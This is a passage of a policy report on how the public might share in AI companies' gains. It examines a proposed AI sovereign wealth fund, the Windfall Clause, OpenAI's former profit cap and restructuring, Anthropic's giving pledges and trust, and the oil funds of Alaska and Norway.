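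The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would also apply this tax to shares that companies issue later, although Sanders's summary of the bill calls it a one-time tax. For every new share that a company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give another to the fund. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and sells new shares to raise $10 billion for a data centre. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $110 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of that and the fund owns $55 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The original owners break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

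Borrowing avoids this problem because a lender receives no shares. The bill would therefore encourage companies to borrow instead of selling shares, and it would most burden developers that lose money and depend on new investors. An amendment could fix this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at the market price, but the fund's stake would then fall below half over time.

The annual payment is also less certain than the summary suggests. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, but Congress would have to pass a law to release the money. It could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. No payment may require the fund to sell its shares. If the fund relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out twice the amount it needed, because private shareholders would own the other half. A $350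 billion payment would therefore require $700 billion in dividends, about 2.7 times NVIDIA's annual net income at its late-2026 pace.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control the fund, voting its shares and choosing its representatives on company boards. Under the bill, the commissioners and these representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue a director for putting these goals ahead of profit. The fund would receive half of every class of share, so a company could not deny the government a vote by giving it only non-voting shares.

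*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Sen. Sanders's office, describes equal representation on each board. The bill goes further by requiring the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. An owner of half the votes can win every seat in an ordinary board election if even a few other shareholders fail to vote.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress.

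### What each person would receive

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. The table divides a 5 per cent annual payout among about 342 million Americans. The calculation assumes that the fund can raise the cash and excludes the fund's running costs.

| Holding | Value | Annual payout | Per person | Per person if valuations halve |
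|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all the companies (Sanders) | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 | $512 |
| 5 per cent of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 | $51 |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 | $4.60 |
| 5 per cent of one company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.30 | $3.70 |

A gift from OpenAI alone would thus be worth less than a month's subscription to most streaming services. Even if every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 per cent, a family of four would receive about $400 a year. Neither sum would replace much of a lost wage, nor would $1,023. AI companies would have to become many times more valuable before such a fund could support people who had lost their jobs.

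The $7 trillion figure is also uncertain. Sanders's summary does not break it down by company, and nobody knows what the AI businesses inside companies like Google and Microsoft would be worth on their own. Share prices would probably fall if investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit.

Altman's annual levy could pay the same amount without making the fund a large owner of any company, if the fund sold the shares as soon as it received them. A 2.5 per cent levy on companies worth $14 trillion would raise $350 billion a year, or $1,023 for each American. But investors would have to buy that much stock every year, which might lower share prices.

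### Shares compared with taxes, levies and gifts

Shares are only one way to collect money from AI companies. In 2025, for example, Sen. Kelly's office outlined a fund, financed partly by AI companies, that would support areas such as education and infrastructure. Anthropic's framework lists possible levies on AI use, measured by tokens, computing or revenue, but does not compare them with shares.

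| Method | When it pays | How companies might avoid it | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shares | On paper at once, but in cash only after dividends or sales | Stay below the size threshold or move abroad | The public and private owners, who both lose if prices fall |
| Profits tax | When companies make taxable profits | Report profits in a country with lower taxes | The public, which collects little in bad years |
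| Levy on tokens, computing or revenue | As soon as people use AI | Run models abroad or redefine what counts | Companies and customers, who pay even if the company makes a loss |
| Donation | When the donor chooses | Give less or nothing | The public, which cannot count on the money |

OpenAI and Anthropic had no third-quarter profits to tax, but NVIDIA, their main supplier, did. An extra 10 per cent tax on its operating profit would raise about $31 billion a year at the late-2026 pace, or $91 per American. This is almost as much as a 5 per cent stake in every company in Sanders's estimate would pay, and the government would collect it in cash. Shares have the advantage of also capturing profits that investors expect but companies have not yet made.

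A levy on revenue is easier to collect from developers that make losses. At 5 per cent, it would raise about $5.4 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, or $16 per American. In the earlier example of the $100 task, a 5 per cent levy on the company's $20 price would take all $1 of its rent, so a higher levy would raise prices or discourage investment.

Levies on tokens are cruder because they ignore how much the text is worth to the customer. Developers could also reduce what they owe by redesigning their models to split text into fewer tokens, without benefiting the public. Large data centres are easier to count than tokens, but a levy on computing would tax an input to production, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against.

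The supposed advantage of free shares is that a company cannot hide them by moving its profits abroad, but it can still move the business itself. Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a company that moves abroad as American if its old shareholders still own most of it, or if it has significant business in the United States and managers there still run it. It exempts companies with substantial operations in their new country. The rules also don't address founders who start new companies abroad, or a start-up that stops growing at $199 million in AI revenue because a few more sales would make its owners give up half the company.

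Requiring companies to give the government free shares can discourage investment as much as a tax can. Korinek and Lockwood's tax on true rent would refund part of every lab's spending, including that of failed labs. Sanders's fund would take half of a successful lab's value without having covered any of the failed labs' costs. This does no immediate damage where investors have already spent their money, but investors in the next generation of companies would know that half of any success belonged to the government.

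### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owned shares in AI companies would profit when they did well, so rules that held them back would reduce its own returns. If a safety rule reduced the value of every company in Sanders's estimate by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American's annual payment would fall by $102. Voters who had come to rely on the money might oppose the rule. If the fund held only a 5 per cent stake in a single trillion-dollar company, the same 10 per cent fall would reduce the annual payment by 73 cents a person, which few people would notice.

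This conflict already exists on a smaller scale, because a government that taxes profits at 21 per cent loses 21 cents in revenue for every dollar its rules cut from taxable profits. A shareholding, unlike a tax, ties the government to particular companies. If a rival took Anthropic's customers, the government would tax the rival's profits instead, but a fund that owned only Anthropic shares would lose money. The government would then have a reason to write rules that favoured the companies whose shares it held.

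Supporters of Sanders's bill can answer that the shares are meant to provide control. The commission could oppose an unsafe product from inside the company, with access to information that a regulator might not see. This is a serious advantage when technology changes faster than legislation. However, the commission would have to choose between safety and the value of a fund it manages, and a separate regulator would face the same political pressure to protect the fund's payments.

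Conversely, a government can use its regulatory powers to obtain shares. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models while considering equity stakes in AI companies. Mueller suggests that these controls could be a step towards public ownership. A company that needs an export licence is in a weak position to refuse a request for a nominally voluntary 5 per cent stake.

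Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) prefers AI that public institutions build themselves. Its example is Apertus, an open model that performs worse than the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models but is far more transparent. A public competitor could put pressure on companies without owning any of them. But it would produce no dividends, and if the government also had a fund that held shares in rival companies, the competitor's success would reduce the fund's value.

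### Who should cast the votes?

A president could also use the fund's votes to press a company to build a factory in a swing state or to suppress criticism. To guard against this, Sanders's bill requires the president to choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four of the seven can belong to one party. Commissioners serve for five years, cannot own AI shares and must publish their votes every quarter. They may not coordinate the conduct of competing companies.

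These protections are weaker when one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three. Four commissioners from one party are enough to win every vote. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

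The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, treats whether the government should acquire such assets and who should govern them as separate questions. It contrasts Sanders's plan with Canada's pension fund, which invests compulsory contributions from workers and employers. The fund's managers work independently of politicians and have a duty to seek good returns for its members. One argument for independent managers is that they are easier to hold accountable, because anyone can compare their returns with the market, whereas a commission with five goals can defend almost any vote by citing one of them.

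Independent managers would defeat part of Sanders's purpose, though. If they cared only about returns, they might vote for job cuts or a hasty product launch. A fund meant mainly to pay people could accept this and leave safety and employment to ordinary law, perhaps by holding non-voting shares, but a fund meant mainly to exercise control could not. It is hard to design one fund that serves both aims well, and the small sums in the table suggest that control is the more important part of Sanders's plan for now.

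### Payments that fall with the market

Although the government would have spent nothing on the shares, the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the public would receive smaller payments. Sanders's summary states instead that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The bill smooths payments a little by basing them on the fund's average value over the year. If valuations halved midway through a year, the payment would fall from $1,023 to about $768 that year and to $512 the next.

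How much this matters depends on why share prices fell. If AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, fewer people would lose their jobs and the smaller payments would do less harm. But prices could also fall because cheap open-weight models had eliminated the developers' profits. AI might then replace just as many workers while the fund paid them half as much. Shares therefore protect people well if a few companies capture the gains from AI, but poorly if competition passes those gains to customers.

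A broader fund would reduce this risk. OpenAI's version would also invest in businesses that adopt AI, some of which would profit from cheaper models. Sanders's fund would initially hold shares only in AI companies and would have to sell some to diversify, which would reduce its voting power.

### Can the government take the shares?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts do not usually treat taxes as takings, which may be why the bill describes the transfer as an excise tax on AI activity. However, in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop that it required them to hand over. Shareholders would argue that a demand for half a company's shares resembles that requirement more than it resembles an ordinary tax.

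They could also argue that this is a tax on owning property. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes other than income taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable for shares held mostly in a few rich states. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies but declined to decide whether Congress can tax wealth. The government would answer that the bill taxes a business activity and collects the tax in shares.

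A gift avoids both problems if it is truly voluntary. A purchase also avoids them, but the public pays full price. Altman's annual levy would face some of the same objections as Sanders's bill because it would also tax the value of companies and collect payment in shares. However, a 2.5 per cent charge looks more like a normal tax than a 50 per cent one.

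## Can AI companies bind themselves to share a windfall?

A company that gives money away voluntarily avoids the legal disputes that a forced transfer of shares would cause, but it can usually change its mind. A Windfall Clause is meant to prevent this by committing the company in advance to give away a rising share of extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign one before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits, which would require a breakthrough that transforms the economy.

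### How the clause works

The clause measures a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because a threshold fixed in dollars would shrink relative to the economy as it grew. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. The rates below are the paper's preliminary suggestions, and the last column assumes a world output of $100 trillion, somewhat less than the real figure.

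| Profits as a share of world output | Rate within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion on $1 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.8 trillion on $10 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Half of any further profit |

Suppose a company makes profits equal to 2 per cent of world output, or $2 trillion, in a year. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion, which is the part above 1 per cent of world output. The total is $209 billion, about 10 per cent of its profits, or roughly $25 for each person in the world.

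At the end of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything. NVIDIA would owe about $1.6 billion, based on its latest pace of about $261 billion a year in net income. A clause signed only by AI model developers would not cover that money.

O'Keefe and colleagues think a company might sign the clause to show that it is serious about developing AI for everyone's benefit. Sharing the gains could also make a drastic political response less likely, and the clause is cheap while a windfall remains improbable. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. They put the present value of the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They use a discount rate of approximately 10 per cent. At exactly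 10 per cent, the expected cost would be about $1 billion.

The directors of an American company must act in its interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this need not rule out a promise to give away $488 billion a year, because courts usually defer to directors who think a gift will benefit the company, even if the benefit is intangible. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The company had been worth $100 million earlier that year, so that sum would have been absurd pay, but the options were worth little when Facebook issued them.

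The comparison is imperfect, because the options also gave Zuckerberg a reason to make Facebook more valuable. The argument is also weaker in 2026, since investors now think very large profits are much more likely. A 10 per cent chance of owing $209 billion a year for ever, starting in ten years, has a present cost of more than $80 billion. Directors could no longer defend such a promise as cheap, but they might still be able to defend it on other grounds, especially at a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, where the law requires them to weigh other people's interests against those of shareholders.

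### Would competing labs sign?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of labs racing to build transformative AI. Each lab has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Safety slows a lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, but a disaster leaves every lab with nothing.

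Labs would rather see a rival win safely than suffer a disaster. Enmity measures how much a lab minds losing to a rival. If enmity is 0.5, the lab considers losing half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other lab can expect a payoff of 0.5s if it loses, so it would cut its own safety almost to 0.5s in order to win. The leader stays ahead only if the difference in safety, 0.5s, is no larger than its lead of 0.2. It therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

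Now suppose both labs sign a clause that gives half the prize to good causes, and both regard giving the prize away as only a fifth as bad as a disaster. Losing matters less, because the loser also values what the winner donates. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 even though it gives away half the prize, and the other lab's rises from 0.2 to 0.47.

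Bova and colleagues find that labs have more to gain from signing a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. In their standard example of a two-lab race, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 per cent. A clause that gave away the entire prize would remove this risk. Both labs would sign it if they valued a donated prize at least 58 per cent as much as one they kept.

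A company with outside shareholders would find this condition hard to meet. In the model, if the labs placed no value on the donations, the clause would cost them money without making them any safer. The proposed clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single lab could block it by refusing.

A lab that signs a windfall clause before anyone knows who is ahead might want to withdraw once it has the lead. Bova and colleagues conclude that this would rarely happen, but their formulas suggest otherwise. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing from it, and in the standard two-lab race the leader is that far ahead 56 per cent of the time. If the clause gives away the whole prize and a donated prize is worth 60 per cent as much to the lab as one it keeps, the leader would prefer no clause 72 per cent of the time. When they compare early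 and late signing, they count a completely safe leader as willing to accept a clause, although such a leader would accept only a clause that pledges nothing.

The model also assumes that the winner pays what it owes. The winner is most tempted to default after the race, when the danger has passed and it already has the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

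### Ways out of the clause

Rising rates give a company a reason to look smaller. If the company earning $2 trillion split into two companies earning $1 trillion each, the total owed would fall from $209 billion to $18 billion. A company could also sign through one subsidiary and earn its profits in another. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could solve part of this problem. For example, the clause could apply to the combined profits of all companies under common control. It would be harder to catch a lab that licensed its best model cheaply to a separate company with many of the same shareholders.

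The AI researcher Jan Leike made a related objection in 2020, in a critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. That would be true if the clause took nearly everything above $1 trillion, but under the rates in the table the company would owe about $2.3 trillion. It could still afford to spend far more on lawyers than any charity trying to make it pay.

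*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay from a study of seven common-law jurisdictions, argues that the law lacks satisfactory remedies if a developer breaks the clause. One difficulty is that English and American courts do not usually enforce a promise of a gift as a contract unless the recipient gives something in return. The parties can sometimes avoid this problem by using a special form, such as a deed in England.

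If the clause is a valid contract and the company refuses to pay after a windfall, the recipients can state how much they have lost. A breach before any windfall is much harder to prove. Suppose a company secretly believes that one of its units has a 30 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and sells the unit cheaply to a friendly shareholder. The recipients would have to persuade a court that they had lost a 30 per cent chance of a fortune that few other people expected.

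Someone also has to bring the case. If the clause benefits humanity in general, no single beneficiary has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. A clause that names one or a few recipients would be easier to enforce.

Investors may prefer to put their money into a rival that has not signed the Windfall Clause. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, a reply from the clause's designers, suggests giving the recipients shares or options instead of cash. Cash owed under the clause is like a debt, which a company pays before its shareholders receive anything. If the recipients hold shares, the company can still raise money by selling new preferred shares with a better claim to the windfall. The directors would also owe the recipients the same duties they owe other shareholders. However, replacing cash with shares reassures investors by weakening the recipients'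 claim, since later investors can be paid first.

A government could tax the windfall before it reached the recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could release a company if the combined burden of taxes and the clause became too heavy. They see one of the clause's main advantages over most taxes as being able to pay people in other countries, but the company's home government would have the most reason to resist those payments. Officials responsible for enforcing a promise can also agree to change it, as they did with OpenAI.

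A company could avoid many of these problems by putting shares into an independent trust before the profits arrive. A trust that owned 10 per cent of the company would receive a tenth of every dividend, and the company would never have to decide whether to honour the promise. Moving profits to an affiliate would hurt the other shareholders as well as the trust, unless they also owned the affiliate.

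The trust would immediately cost the existing owners 10 per cent of the company, whereas the clause would cost them nothing unless the windfall arrived. The trust's share would stay at 10 per cent however large the profits became, while the clause would take 18 per cent of the profits of a company earning a tenth of world output.

### OpenAI's profit cap

No major AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, but OpenAI once had a rule with a similar purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Any profits above investors' caps would belong to the nonprofit.

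OpenAI reportedly changed the terms in 2023 so that the caps on investors' returns would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would become a 619-fold cap after ten years, and an investment that grew by less than 20 per cent a year would never reach its cap. The nonprofit's claim would have lost much of its value even if OpenAI had never abolished the caps.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have received a stake rumoured to be worth $30 billion, or about 9 to 19 per cent of the company, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan. Altman later argued that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors also wanted a change, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank could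 reduce its planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets in their states. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025 without opposition from either state.

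The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, then worth $130 billion, in the company. It gave up its claim to profits above the caps but received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. OpenAI said the warrant would take effect if its share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, but did not say how many shares the Foundation would get.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. To see why, suppose the caps would have let investors and employees receive $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the warrant and assumes that the Foundation's stake stays at 26 per cent, although sales of new shares reduce it.

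| Total paid to all owners over OpenAI's lifetime | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Foundation's money with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it earns a windfall, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. A large enough warrant could make up part of the difference. The Foundation can also sell some of its shares and spend the money now, while a claim on profits above the caps might not have paid anything for decades.

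Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* summarises the conditions that the attorneys general attached to their decision. A safety committee can stop the release of a new model. Members of the nonprofit's board must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and senior members of the company must do so every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. The attorneys general can go to court if there is a dispute about the conditions. The conditions mainly protect safety and oversight, and they did not restore the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps.

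Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control over the business is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on it. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days. This suggests that a legal right to control a company may give little actual control if employees and investors can leave.

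The Foundation also promised $25 billion for health research and protection against risks from AI, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the promise would take 25 years to fulfil.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate investor, got more definite terms. According to Fortune (2025), it keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft has the money and the motive to enforce these terms.

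### Anthropic's pledges and its trust

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the pledges are not legally binding and that Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A charity could hardly sue a founder for withdrawing a pledge that was openly revocable.

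The founders may still keep their pledge. They have repeated it in public, and breaking it would damage their reputations. They would also lose little control of the company by keeping it. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help to direct the special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Restrictions on selling shares after the IPO last up to a year for the founders, so it is too early to judge them by what they have given.

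Anthropic has gone further by placing 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of the company, in a Public Benefit Fund. At the early-December price of $119.68, the shares were worth about $101 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund could make grants to nonprofits or pay groups such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and has not announced who will run it or when it will pay. A parent company can normally take assets back from a wholly owned subsidiary unless a contract or other rule prevents it.

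The fund's stake may grow with the company, much as payments under a Windfall Clause would. Anthropic's board can add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the IPO price of $83, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

The effect of a very large rise depends on how Anthropic defines the later steps. If the value has to rise by another 50 per cent each time, a tenfold increase would allow five additions, enough to bring the fund to 15 per cent of the company. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same increase would allow 18 additions and bring the fund to 41 per cent. The board may add these shares, but Anthropic has not announced any requirement that it do so.

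Gifts by employees are harder to reverse. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches each pledged share with up to three more. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion at a share price of $95. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. They cannot take shares back after putting them into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which donors recommend grants. But these funds have no minimum annual payout, so the money may take a long time to reach anyone.

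Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust can elect a majority of the board (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It chooses four of the seven directors, and the trustees appoint their own successors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Its power comes from a single special share with no expiry date (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

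If Anthropic ignored the trust's choice of directors, the trust could probably ask a court to enforce that choice. But the trust's stock gives it no claim to profits. The directors it elected could increase the company's giving or decide that the money was better spent on computing.

The trust's power may also be less secure than it looks. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found nothing in the company's pre-IPO charter that let shareholders override the trust, but noted that the agreement governing the trust is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Both groups own a lot of stock, so they might want to overrule the trust if its directors planned to give away much of the profits.

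Outsiders cannot enforce Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation either, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over it. A translator who lost work to AI could not sue over that duty unless she owned enough of the company.

| Commitment | What the company or donor has handed over | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26 per cent of the company and a warrant | The Foundation, as a shareholder |
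| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | No money, but rights to information and notice | The attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5 per cent of the company, to its own subsidiary | Probably no outside recipient, on the terms announced so far |
| Anthropic employees' completed gifts | Shares | The charity that holds them |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The right to elect most of the board | The trust, over its voting rights |

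### What makes a promise hard to revise

OpenAI's cap shows that a written formula and a named recipient are not enough to bind a company. The nonprofit had a legal claim to everything above the caps, but its board also controlled the business, which needed new investors. When OpenAI wanted to change the terms, the same board represented both the nonprofit and the business. A separate board with no duty to the business would have had more reason to hold out for a better price. The Public Benefit Fund has a similar weakness as long as Anthropic controls it.

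Outsiders whose consent the company needs can make a difference. Between the first proposal and the final restructuring, the nonprofit's stake rose from at most 19 per cent to 26 per cent, and it kept formal control. The attorneys general could go to court, and former employees and campaigners were pressing them to do so. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement they caused. The attorneys general also allowed the cap to be removed, so a promise that depends on officials holds only if they are willing to refuse changes to it.

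Promises are also firmer when they leave less to the company's discretion. The Foundation's $25 billion has no timetable, and Anthropic's board can decide at each milestone whether to add shares to its fund. A warrant with a published price, date and number of shares would give its holder a claim that a court could enforce. If an independent trust held such a warrant, its stake would grow automatically in a windfall, and investors would know in advance how much of the company they might lose.

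How binding a commitment is depends mostly on whether the shares already belong to someone the company does not control. Founders who have only made a pledge can reconsider it every year, but an employee who has given shares to a charity cannot take them back when the price rises. Altman's idea of giving the US government 5 per cent of each leading AI company would put the shares outside the companies' control, although the public would still depend on the government's own promise to share the returns.

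## What do oil and mineral funds show about keeping promises to share?

Governments have been promising to save or share oil money for half a century, so there is a record of which promises they kept. Alaska and the Canadian province of Alberta both set up funds in 1976. Alaska still pays its residents every year, but a governor halved the payment in 2016. Alberta stopped its regular deposits after 11 years. Norway built the world's largest fund of its kind. Chad rewrote its rules for oil money about two and a half years after it began producing oil.

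### Alaska protected the savings but not the payments

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund by amending the state constitution. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25 per cent of its mineral royalties, lease rents and similar income into the fund. The state can use the principal, the money it has paid in, only for investments that earn an income. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court said the amendment was meant to save for the future and to stop politicians from wasting the oil money about to arrive.

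Alaska's annual dividend comes from an ordinary law; the amendment did not promise anyone a payment. The first version of the law, in 1980, would have paid people more the longer they had lived in the state. The US Supreme Court struck down that version because it treated residents unequally. The state paid its first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982.

The formula in the law takes 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents as dividends. If the fund had earned $10 billion over five years, the dividends would total $1.05 billion, or $1,750 each for 600,000 people. Using five years of income keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the payment.

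In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, so each resident received $1,022. Overriding the veto required three quarters of the legislators, and they did not hold a vote. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend law to move money automatically each year.

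The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each year's governor and legislature to control spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for income coming out. The legislature must therefore appropriate money for dividends every year, and the governor can veto the appropriation. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes the complaint that the governor and legislature can now ignore a law that requires the payments.

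In 2018 the legislature limited its annual withdrawals from the fund to 5.25 per cent of the fund's five-year average value at first and 5 per cent later. This rule protects the fund, but it covers dividends and public services together and does not set the share for each. It is also an ordinary law, which a later legislature can change.

Public services have received most of the money since then. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the fund now pays for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations, and puts the cost of that year's dividend at $685 million. If the fund's average value were $80 billion, a 5 per cent draw would be $4 billion and the dividends would take about 17 per cent of it. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The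 other $1,000 is what Alaskans received in 1982, when prices were less than a third of today's. Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* reports that the $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest dividend ever after inflation.

The savings have fared much better. The fund was worth $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports that the fund has earned $114.5 billion since 1977 and distributed $51.4 billion of that.

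### Norway tightened its own rule

Norway's parliament set up its oil fund by an ordinary law in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state's oil revenue goes into the fund, and money comes out only when parliament votes to use it in the national budget. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than direct payments.

Since 2001, a political guideline has limited withdrawals over time to the return the government expects the fund to earn after inflation, which it first estimated at 4 per cent a year. The government may withdraw more in a recession and less in a boom. It lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. The fund's actual return after inflation and costs averaged 4.3 per cent a year from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*.

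Governments seldom choose to give themselves less money to spend. The fund's growth made that choice easier for Norway, since 3 per cent of the fund in 2017 was more money than 4 per cent had been four years earlier. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.5 trillion, at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Three per cent of that is about 660 billion kroner a year, or roughly $13,000 for each Norwegian.

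Norway's finance ministry decides the overall investment strategy, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages the fund and publishes its results, good or bad. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported a loss of 278 billion kroner, or $31 billion, mainly because rising interest rates reduced the value of the fund's bonds (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter*, 2026). The fund's value in kroner fell by 670 billion from the 22,683 billion listed for June in Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. The drop was about as much as the government could withdraw in a year, but under the 3 per cent guideline it lowers annual withdrawals by only about 20 billion kroner.

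Professional managers have not kept politics out of the fund entirely. The Hoover Institution points to continuing disputes over the fund's ethical guidelines, which companies it should exclude and how it should use its votes.

### Alberta stopped saving

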